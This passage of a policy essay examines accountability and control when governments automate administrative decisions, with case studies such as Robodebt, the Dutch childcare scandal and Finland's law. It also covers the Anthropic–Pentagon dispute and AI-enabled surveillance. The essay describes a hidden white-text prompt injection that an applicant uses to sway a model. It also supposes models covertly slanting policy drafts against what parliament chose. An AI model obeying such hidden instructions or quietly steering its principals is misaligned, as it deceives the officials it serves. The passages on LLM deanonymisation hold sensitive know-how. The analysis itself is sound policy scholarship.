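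Automation can interrupt every step. Suppose the invented agency's system wrongly refuses the man with multiple sclerosis. No caseworker handled his file, so the agency may not learn of the mistake unless he complains. The official who replies to him may not know why the system refused him, and the supplier may treat the reason as a trade secret. If he sues, the agency can pay him before the judge rules, and then no court examines a fault that may have affected thousands of others. If a court does find a fault, a programmer, a tester, a lawyer and a director may each have contributed a little to it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. It is much older than computers, but automation increases the number of people involved.

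### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can do this, as can an operator who has read the manual. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could foresee. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves somebody waiting for half an hour. If nobody was careless, it seems unfair to blame anyone. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

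The usual reply is that someone always chose to deploy the system. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to design and test such machines and who must answer for them. Schmitz and Bryson make a similar point about ethics sinks.

This reply identifies someone who must answer, but that person may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the agency's director replaces officials who get 80 percent of claims right with a system that gets 95 percent right. With 100,000 claims a year, wrong decisions fall from 20,000 to 5,000. The director knows that about 5,000 people will get a wrong decision, but not which people. If the man with multiple sclerosis is one of them, parliament can ask the director to justify her choice, and she has a good justification. He is still owed a correction and his money,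 even if nobody deserves punishment.

In the best-known scandals over automated decisions, however, many people had done something wrong.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare administration used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took income totals from tax records and spread them evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each, and so failed to report A$13,000 while she was on benefits. People in her position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Officials had previously done much of this checking themselves.

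When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Officials knew of the legal problem from the start. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation, according to the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. The commission's 2023 report found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed his colleagues to be misled by failing to ask an obvious question about its legality. Morrison rejected the finding.

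The scheme also avoided a public ruling on its legality for years. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The rulings therefore helped only the people who had brought the cases, and the scheme continued. The government did not concede the point in the Federal Court until November 2019.

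The Australian government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Those who had already left could no longer be demoted or fined, so taxpayers bore most of the cost.

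### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. For years it demanded the whole allowance back over small errors, such as a missing document, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it also used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system did not show why it had flagged a family, so they could not have explained the reason to the parents.

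The model was only part of the cause. The authority also pursued whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing demands until October 2019.

Reports give very different numbers of victims because they count different things:

- About 300 parents were caught up in the case of one childminding agency, which brought the scandal to light.
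- About 26,000 was the common estimate of affected parents when the government resigned in January 2021.
- Almost 70,000 parents later applied for redress.
- The state had recognised more than 40,000 of these applicants as victims by 2025.

None of these figures shows how many people the model harmed, since parents could qualify for redress without the model ever having flagged them.

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which criticised ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts.

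The cabinet took responsibility by resigning on January 15, 2021, but the individuals involved faced surprisingly few consequences. An election was already due two months later, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won it and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the Dutch state is immune from prosecution. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

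### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nurses had previously used their own judgement, but now they filled in a long questionnaire, and the algorithm put each patient in a category with a fixed number of hours. It missed one amputee's needs because he had no "foot problems". Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The programme served about 8,000 people, and nearly half lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented some of them.

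*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) reports that nurses could not explain the algorithm's cuts to care, and that state officials also struggled to explain them in court. The algorithm's designer told The Verge that explaining it was somebody else's job. No one discovered until the litigation that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people.

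The courts did better than in the other two cases. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order protecting the patients who had sued. In 2018, a judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the department had not properly told the public about the change. He did not rule on whether the algorithm measured people's needs correctly. The state replaced the algorithm with another assessment system.

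All three systems were crude. One divided annual income by 26, another treated foreign nationality as suspicious, and the third turned questionnaire answers into a number. The cases show how institutions fail, but they are weak evidence about systems that reason better than officials. A modern language model would probably notice that a woman had worked for only half the year, but it would not make a department act on legal advice that the department preferred to ignore. Anyone with a calculator could refute a Robodebt notice, whereas some failures of better systems might be harder to prove.

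### Finland names the people responsible

Finland has the fullest legal answer to the problem of many hands. Section 118 of its constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone who suffers from an unlawful act or omission may demand the official's punishment and claim damages. Only human beings, not authorities, can be criminally liable, according to the Finnish Government's 2022 bill on automated decisions, *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande*. For criminal liability, the official must have broken a duty deliberately or carelessly, and the breach must be more than minor.

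Section 118 is written for decisions made by officials, but Finnish agencies had automated millions of decisions before any general law allowed it. The tax administration alone issues at least 14.5 million a year. According to the Finnish parliament, two watchdogs, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the chancellor of justice, found that automation at the tax and social insurance agencies lacked the necessary legal basis.

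In 2018 and 2019, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee criticized four bills that would have allowed automated decisions in particular fields. In opinion 62/2018, on a bill concerning the immigration service, the committee held that it was not enough for the experts who wrote the system's rules to be liable as officials in a general way, because their link to each decision was too indirect. A later bill made the service's director general responsible. In opinion 7/2019 the committee called this imaginary and artificial, since nobody could tell which acts the director general would answer for. The social insurance agency argued that its records always showed who was responsible. The chancellor replied that the chain of responsibility could become so complicated that holding anyone liable would be almost impossible.

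The law that followed took effect on May 1, 2023. The Administrative Procedure Act, as published in the state's legal database (Finlex, 2003), allows an authority to automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration or a person has already dealt with the part that does. People who do not get what they asked for must be able to request a free reconsideration. Outside tax and customs, a machine may not decide that request.

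Before the law passed, the committee demanded a clearer text, warning in its January 2023 opinion, Grundlagsutskottet's *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*, that the draft was too vague to assign responsibility correctly. The final version, Suomen säädöskokoelma's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), requires authorities to record who is responsible for each of several tasks. The right-hand column gives invented examples of failures that would point to each person.

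| Responsible person | Duty | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approver of the rules | Check that the written rules are lawful | The rules contain the wrong income limit |
| Person in charge of quality assurance | Ensure, before launch and after changes, that the system matches the rules | The software applies a different limit, and no test reveals it |
| Person in charge of monitoring and errors | Watch the quality of decisions and have faults corrected | Complaints reveal the fault, but nobody acts for months |
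| Person who takes the decision to deploy | Establish that the legal conditions for automation are met | The agency automates claims that need individual consideration |

For at least five years, the authority must be able to show which rules it used to decide a case and where a person took part. The law also extends officials' criminal liability to other public employees who do this work, such as software testers, except that a court cannot remove these employees from office.

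Under such a law, an Australian official would have had to sign off on income averaging as lawful before it launched. Few would have wanted to, given the 2014 legal advice on file. This deterrent may be more valuable than any later prosecution.

Prosecutions will probably be rare. A fault may result from several small mistakes, none serious enough to be a crime, and a Nordic Council of Ministers report notes that Finnish law does not recognise joint official accountability. Compensation is easier to obtain. The Finnish Government bill explains that a public body can owe damages even if nobody can show which employee was at fault. Another weakness of the law is that each authority judges for itself which cases need no individual consideration.

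The law also avoids the hardest problem by requiring a person to write the rules in advance, which excludes machine learning from fully automated decisions. A language model has no such written rules for an approver to check. The transport agency Traficom says it does not use learning AI for these decisions. Neither does the state treasury, Valtiokonttori (2026), which has approved automation for routine damages claims against the state.

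Finland is considering how far to go beyond rule-based systems. The justice ministry's study *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (Oikeusministeriö, 2025) is examining the legal conditions for using AI in administrative procedure and runs until the end of 2027. The 2022 bill ruled out advice chatbots that work without human supervision, partly because it was unsettled who would be liable for them. The Finnish Government (2026) has since proposed a law on automated advice, meant to apply from January 2027 or soon afterwards.

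### Learning before punishment

The Finnish legal scholar Hanne Hirvonen doubts that the threat of punishment makes automated decisions safer. She draws on research into accidents in aviation, medicine and railways, which suggests that people hide their mistakes if they expect blame. Prosecutors also tend to look for one culprit when an accident had many causes. Hirvonen would put more weight on sharing information about errors, learning from them and compensating the people they harmed. She would keep personal responsibility but model it on "just culture", which EU law already applies to civil aviation. This approach protects people who report safety problems, but not those who cause harm deliberately or seriously disregard an obvious risk.

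Her proposal suits honest technical mistakes. A programmer who notices that the software mishandles cerebral palsy should report it the same day, but is less likely to do so if the report could lead to a criminal charge. Hirvonen also thinks that clear duties protect officials from unfair blame. The Finnish law is therefore broadly compatible with her approach, as long as only serious failures are crimes.

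But in the worst failures in Australia and the Netherlands, lawyers warned in writing and more senior people failed to act, so fear of reporting problems was not the cause. A culture of learning would have protected Palmen, but it would not have forced anyone to follow her advice. Sanctions are most useful against people who receive such a warning and do nothing.

Aviation also differs from welfare in who suffers from a mistake. A crash can kill the crew and ruin the airline, so everyone involved has a strong reason to learn from it. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim saves money, and Robodebt was introduced partly to produce savings. Compensation can reduce this incentive if it comes out of the agency's own budget and exceeds what the agency saved. Victims can also receive it before anyone is found to be at fault. It is probably best to correct errors and compensate victims first,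 protect people who report faults, and punish only those who conceal or ignore them.

### Blame for following good advice

When AI only advises, the official who signs the decision remains answerable for it. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim from a man with multiple sclerosis, and the official defers to it although she would have granted the claim. Suppose also that she is right in only about 17 percent of her disagreements with the system. Deferring was then the better choice, even if the refusal turns out to be wrong. Punishing her for the result would teach her colleagues to trust their own judgement in cases where it is usually worse than the system's. She does deserve blame if she ignored a specific reason to doubt the recommendation, such as evidence that the system did not have.

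Suppose she rejects the recommendation and is wrong. If she relied on such evidence and recorded it, her decision was still reasonable. If she only had a feeling about the claimant, she knowingly preferred the weaker judgement, and somebody lost money or received money they weren't entitled to. It is fair to ask her to account for that. A single case would rarely justify punishment, but a long record of mistaken overrides might justify moving her to other work.

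Officials may be blamed less for a wrong decision if they followed an AI system's advice than if they rejected it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had advised standard care, doctors who accepted the advice were less likely to be held liable than those who rejected it. When it had advised unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce their liability. These were invented medical cases, and judges may reason differently from the public. But if officials expect to be judged in a similar way, they will often be safest agreeing with the system, even when they have good evidence against it.

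An agency could counter this by judging officials on what they knew and did at the time, whichever way they decided, but it would also have to consider what they had a chance to do. An official who gets four minutes to review a 900-page file cannot fairly answer for missing a mistake on page 612, but the manager who set the time limit can, as can the director who told parliament that a person reviews every case.

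## Whether elected politicians can direct an administration they cannot follow

The director who tells parliament that a person reviews every case may know that each review lasts four minutes, but her minister probably doesn't. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (the minister) hands work to an agent (the agency) because she lacks the time or skill to do it herself. The agent then knows more about the work than she does and may want something else, such as a larger budget or a stricter benefits policy than the one voters chose. The minister mostly sees results and can't easily tell whether bad ones come from poor work or bad luck.

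Voters delegate to parliament, and parliament to the government, so the chain of legitimation is also a chain of principals and agents. AI adds two links, the system and the company that supplies it. Wuttke and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory fits AI systems even though they have no intentions. An official may depart from her instructions because she disagrees with them, and a system may do so because of skewed training data or a badly stated goal, but in both cases the minister has to notice. The theory also usually assumes that the principal can dictate the terms, but a government that depends on a few large suppliers often can't.

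### Controls designed for people

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), the American scholars Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators get much of their control over agencies that know more than they do from procedure. An agency that has to announce a planned rule, take comments and explain its choice can't surprise politicians with a finished policy, and the groups that stand to lose have time to warn their representatives. Politicians can also inspect agencies regularly, wait for complaints, appoint and dismiss the people in charge, or cut the budget.

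Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions that arise when a government delegates work to AI, each of which weakens different instruments of control. Assessability is whether anyone can understand the system's decisions, and it matters most for inspection. Contestability is whether anyone can challenge those decisions, and complaints are useless without it. Dependency is how hard it would be for the government to take the work back, and a minister who can't do without a system has little use for the power to dismiss it or cut its funding.

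Procedural controls probably carry over best to AI systems. Caputo's rule that agencies must announce material changes to a model, for example, extends them to software. The duty to give reasons may lose some of its value, though. An official defending a bad decision in writing needed time and risked embarrassment in front of colleagues. A language model can write a respectable defence of either outcome in seconds, so politicians will learn less from the reasons and need to rely more on tests.

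AI could make an administration easier to direct by letting ministers test a policy before it takes effect. Suppose a new minister promised voters that the benefits agency would stop refusing people whose illnesses come and go. If 400 officials decided the claims, some would misread or resist her new guidance, and she might not learn the result for a year. If an AI system decided them, her staff could first run 1,000 old refusals through it under the new guidance. If it reversed only 12, she would know that the guidance had hardly worked. If it reversed 900, she might have promised more than she could pay for. She would not need to understand the model, but she would need independent staff to choose the files and read a sample of the results.

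Relying on complaints takes politicians less effort than carrying out inspections, because other people do the watching. In 1984, McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared complaints to fire alarms and inspections to police patrols. But some people complain more readily than others. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants who work with AI in Amsterdam. Several pointed out that affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service as a result. People may also not know that an algorithm helped decide their case, and they see only their own case, so they rarely recognise a general fault. One interviewee said the city is quick to treat someone who objects as a difficult citizen, when ten similar complaints should make it suspect the system.

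Politicians cannot change an AI system's behaviour through their power to appoint and dismiss, but they can still use it to put pressure on the official who chose the system, and they can threaten to cancel the supplier's contract. Control over budgets gives them similar indirect influence. Neither threat is credible if the agency has let its experienced caseworkers go and no other system can handle its records. This dependence leads to "failure by success".

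### Whose values the system follows

Even a minister with a free choice of supplier may not get a system that follows her policy. *Human Realignment*, a trolley experiment that Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim published in 2025, showed that instructions shift some models' values much more than others. Google's Gemini largely applied whichever moral theory it was given, and the model from the French company Mistral did so to some extent. Meta's Llama kept sacrificing one person to save five almost regardless of the theory, while Anthropic's Claude resisted utilitarian reasoning.

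Suppose a parliament decides how hospitals should ration intensive care in a pandemic, and the health ministry asks a model to draft the guidance. Llama might keep steering the draft towards a utilitarian approach that parliament had rejected, while Claude might resist one that parliament had adopted. Officials would notice if the model openly refused, but they might miss it if the model slanted the list of options it gave them.

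The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Ministers seldom tell anyone to apply a moral theory, and a model may follow a detailed rule about intensive care more faithfully than an instruction to be a utilitarian. The companies have since released newer models. Engel is fairly hopeful, because the experiment shows that a government can discover a model's leanings by testing it. A ministry could do this before signing a contract, using the choices it expects the system to face.

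Outsiders can also try to direct a system. Engel mentions a trick in which an applicant types an instruction in white letters on a white background. The official cannot see it, but the model reads it and may decide in the applicant's favour. If it does, the minister's policy fails because the system followed the applicant's instruction.

### Software that outlasts a government

A system can also keep applying the policies of a government that voters have removed. Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 interviewees a film about an imaginary camera car that finds rubbish in the street, and asked what would stop citizens from challenging such a system. The interviewees described how a council's political preferences become operating rules, which programmers then turn into code. When a new government takes office and changes the policy, nobody routinely updates the rules and the software to match.

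Human officials can also be slow to adopt new priorities after an election, but they know from the news that the government has changed. A parking system will apply the old council's priorities until someone changes the setting, and the politicians who could order the change may not know that the setting exists. Interviewees said that the politicians who commission such systems often know too little to debate them properly, while the developers who understand them are not accountable to voters.

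Contracts make the delay worse. Amsterdam's tenders typically last three years, and if the city wants something different in the meantime, such as more transparency, it has to wait for the next tender. A council elected for four years just after its predecessor signed a contract could therefore spend most of its term under the predecessor's conditions. The city has more control over systems it develops itself. In one project, it decided what to outsource mainly by how often it expected changes in the law to require an update.

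These are the impressions of 17 people in one city, ten of them from the department for innovation, and they mostly describe conventional software. A language model that takes written instructions would be quicker to change, but somebody would still have to know which instructions contain political choices. An agency could list these choices, such as its ratio of unjustified payments to wrongful refusals, and give the list to every new minister to confirm or change. Contracts could let the government make such changes at any time.

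### When a supplier sets conditions

Governments rely on private suppliers even for tools that help them listen to the public. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Britain's Consult, which sorts responses to official consultations, runs on an OpenAI model, and the responsible department prefers to call its dealings with such companies collaboration instead of procurement. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested how far a supplier may restrict an elected government's use of its product.

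American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military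 contractors from any commercial activity with it.

The government's case rests on the chain of legitimation. Voters chose the president, the president appointed Hegseth, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that it can't expect to become part of military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. A department official said Anthropic had told the department it would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception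 to either limit. If so, a commander would have good reason to object.

Anthropic replied that military decisions belonged to the department and that it had never objected to a particular operation. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offers too little protection. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

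The courts have split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the statute on supply chain risks. She found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use. She also noted, and neither side disputed, that the department was free to choose another supplier.

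On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority said the company's good intentions didn't matter because the definition of a supply chain risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. They rejected the free speech claim because the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the statute does not cover "a contractor's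 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The ruling lets the department remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive before.

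The two courts described Anthropic's technical power differently. Lin stressed that the company can't see, change or switch off a model once the department has it, so it can't enforce its limits. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Both can be true, because a supplier that can't access a delivered model still decides how to train the next one. In 2025 the federal disease control agency used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

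Whether a supplier's conditions amount to a veto depends mostly on whether the government can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. When one of many suppliers refuses, it is only declining to take part, and the government loses little. But if one company had the only capable system, its terms would in effect become public policy that voters could not change, which would be troubling even if the terms were wise.

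The government's response raises a different concern. Choosing another supplier is an ordinary decision for an elected government, but cutting a company off from every military contractor's business is a much heavier penalty, and other suppliers will notice. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

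Congress could pass a law setting out which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons are allowed. It would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary, whereas Anthropic's limits stopped constraining the department once it could turn to another supplier.

### Control with nobody left to refuse

A government could also gain too much control over its administration. *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened dismissal, the oldest instrument of control. In March 2025 President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2026 the Supreme Court used her case to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, a precedent that had protected a member of the same commission.

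The democratic argument for the ruling is that a president must be able to direct the administration if voters are to judge the president on what it does. But the heads of an agency that investigates companies now have a reason to ask what the president thinks of each company. Career officials have lost protection as well. Caputo notes that a rule from February 2026 created a class of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will, without the usual procedures and appeals.

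An official can refuse a president's order even if the president can dismiss him for it. In September 1972 John Dean, the White House counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of hundreds of people linked to President Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. The next year Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than carry out the order. The next official in line obeyed, but the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

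An obedient AI system could have started the tax investigations the same afternoon, and far fewer people would have been able to disclose them. Suppose the invented benefits agency receives a secret order to refuse claims from districts that voted for the opposition, and each person who knows about it has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 400 officials know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98 percent. If an AI system does the work and only five people know, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

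Real officials are less reliable than this calculation suggests, because each looks to the others in deciding what to do. Robodebt ran for four years even though many officials were involved and lawyers had warned that it was unlawful. Officials can also frustrate lawful reforms, as Prussian officials did when Frederick the Great tried to abolish serfdom. An elected government is entitled to have its lawful policies carried out, even those officials dislike.

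Under section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Service Act, an official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell her superior and, if that fails, the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it. She can demand the confirmation in writing, which few superiors will want to give for an order they know to be unlawful. Even after confirmation, she must refuse if the act would violate human dignity or if she can recognise that it is a punishable offence.

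### Systems that follow the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose a similar duty for machines in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse to break core rules such as those of constitutional and criminal law. They call agents that would break the law whenever it served their principal "AI henchmen". They think programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code one rule at a time, as earlier scholars imagined, because language models can read and apply laws in ordinary language. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents, which need not mean giving them rights.

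A duty to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of what the state loses when it replaces officials with AI systems. An AI system might even refuse more reliably than an official, because it has no income or career to protect and so the threat of dismissal would not sway it. A system bound by this duty might have refused to send out Robodebt notices, since the legal objection was simple and already on file.

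The hardest question is whose reading of the law an AI system should follow. A system that deferred to the government's lawyers would have accepted the 2002 memos in which US Justice Department lawyers defended brutal interrogation methods as lawful. But if it relied on its own reading, it could block an elected government on a question the courts had not settled, and that reading would depend partly on how a private company had trained it. The supplier would again have a veto over the state, and this veto would be harder to see than one written into a contract.

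False alarms are another problem. Suppose a system receives 10,000 instructions a year, ten of them unlawful. If it objects to nine of those ten and to 1 percent of the lawful ones, it raises about 109 objections, of which only nine are justified. A government could not work if every objection blocked an instruction. The German procedure suggests a compromise, in which the system refuses only what is clearly criminal and carries out any other order it objects to once a named person has confirmed it in writing. A minister who resigns in protest can tell the newspapers, but the system's objection might reach only the person who gave the order, so an independent body, such as a court or parliament's auditors, should receive a copy of each objection.

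A determined government could also hide what it was doing. Dean's list would have looked like an ordinary audit list if nobody had told the system where the names came from. Officials might split an unlawful operation into harmless-looking steps, or replace the system with one that would comply. Anthropic lost its place in the department's supply chain within days of refusing a contract term, and a government could treat the maker of a system that refuses unlawful orders the same way. The legislature would therefore have to require such systems by statute, and somebody outside the executive would have to check that agencies used them.

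Even an AI system that followed the law perfectly would not protect people from a bad law. Officials sometimes soften harsh rules by overlooking a missed deadline or giving a family another week, but a strictly law-following system might enforce every rule. It would also carry out any surveillance the law permits. Anthropic and the department disagreed about such surveillance because Anthropic thought the law had not kept up with what AI makes it possible to learn about people.

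## What capable systems let the state learn, and the legal limits

A state can learn more about people without collecting anything new. Its offices already hold tax returns, benefit claims, fines, school records and letters of complaint. Much of this has gone unused because nobody had time to read it or to connect one office's files with another's. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, and could not follow everybody. Privacy law mostly regulates what the state may collect and for what purpose. Legislators could rely on the cost of clerical work to limit what the state learned from the records it already held, but AI systems are now removing that cost.

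### More knowledge from the same records

Suppose the man with multiple sclerosis tells the benefits agency that he lives alone. The parking office has issued a permit for a second car at his address, and the school office has a child registered there. Each office had an ordinary reason to keep its record. Together, the records suggest a partner whose income might reduce his benefit, but they would look the same if he had taken in a lodger and her son. Computers have matched records for decades, but older programs usually needed a shared number or a consistent spelling. A language model can work out that two differently worded letters concern the same household.

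According to the advocacy group ARI, the US Department of Homeland Security has already spent millions of dollars on systems from Palantir and Babel Street that combine social media monitoring with visa records to produce automated threat assessments of foreigners. Combining data can also expose the state itself. Defence24's *Trading in data, including soldiers' data* describes a report by Congress's audit office on how combining scattered digital traces can reveal information that endangers military personnel and their families.

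A system can also infer things a person never disclosed. The man did not tell the parking office about his illness, but a system might infer it because he has appealed against three fines on the grounds that he could not get back to his car in time. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from ordinary online posts. The system succeeded 86.7 percent of the time on a benchmark of invented users and 84.6 percent of the time on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit posts. It cited supporting evidence for more than 98 percent of its predictions. The researchers wanted to help people rewrite the few posts that reveal these attributes, but an investigator could use the same citations to build a case.

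Pictures let a system infer more about a person. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used invented profiles, several models identified a person's sex more than 95 percent of the time when they had images as well as text. Researchers have given this kind of inference little attention. *Position* (2025), a review of work on language models and privacy, found that only 5.8 percent of that work dealt with inferring attributes indirectly.

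Removing names from data offers less protection than it used to. An older study found that postcode, date of birth and sex could single out 87 percent of Americans. Matching people this way required structured data, so those who wrote under a pseudonym were fairly safe unless an investigator had a reason to spend hours on them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 226 of them (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names they gave were correct.

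These people had once linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than most. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had identified 6 of 24 scientists. Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33, although they had to judge for themselves whether the matches were right. However, they cite another team's finding that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

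The agents used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but running them cost only $1 to $4 per profile. At that price, a government could try to identify a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million. Lermen and colleagues list surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists as a possible use.

Low cost also lets an office read all its files instead of a sample. If the benefits agency held 100,000 files of 900 pages each, an official who read 300 pages a day would need more than 1,300 working years to read them all. When offices read only samples, most people's small lapses went unnoticed, along with some serious fraud. A system that reads every page can look for both, and it can reread the files whenever a minister has a new question.

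### Five thousand frauds among a million people

Suppose a government screens one million people for benefit fraud, which 0.5 percent of them commit. The system catches 95 percent of the 5,000 guilty people and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 995,000 others. It therefore flags 4,750 guilty people and 19,900 innocent ones. Only about one flagged person in five has done anything wrong, even though the system is right about 98 percent of the population. A better system would wrongly flag fewer people:

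| Share of innocent people flagged | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 4,750 | 19,900 | 19 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 4,750 | 1,990 | 70 percent |
| 0.02 percent | 4,750 | 199 | 96 percent |

The Dutch childcare scandal shows how much harm a wrongful suspicion can do, and critics of fraud detection often stress the innocent people it flags. This objection loses force as systems improve, and it can even become an argument for more surveillance. Suppose the agency could move from the first row of the table to the second if it also had everyone's bank statements. It could truthfully tell parliament that the statements would spare 17,910 innocent people an investigation. The 250 guilty people it still missed would give it a reason to ask for more data the following year.

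Accuracy also makes it worthwhile to search for rarer offences. If only 100 people in the million had committed an offence, the system in the first row would flag 95 of them and almost 20,000 innocent people, so no sensible police force would use it. The system in the last row would flag the same 95 and about 200 innocent people. A government might well consider that acceptable and screen the whole population for one offence after another.

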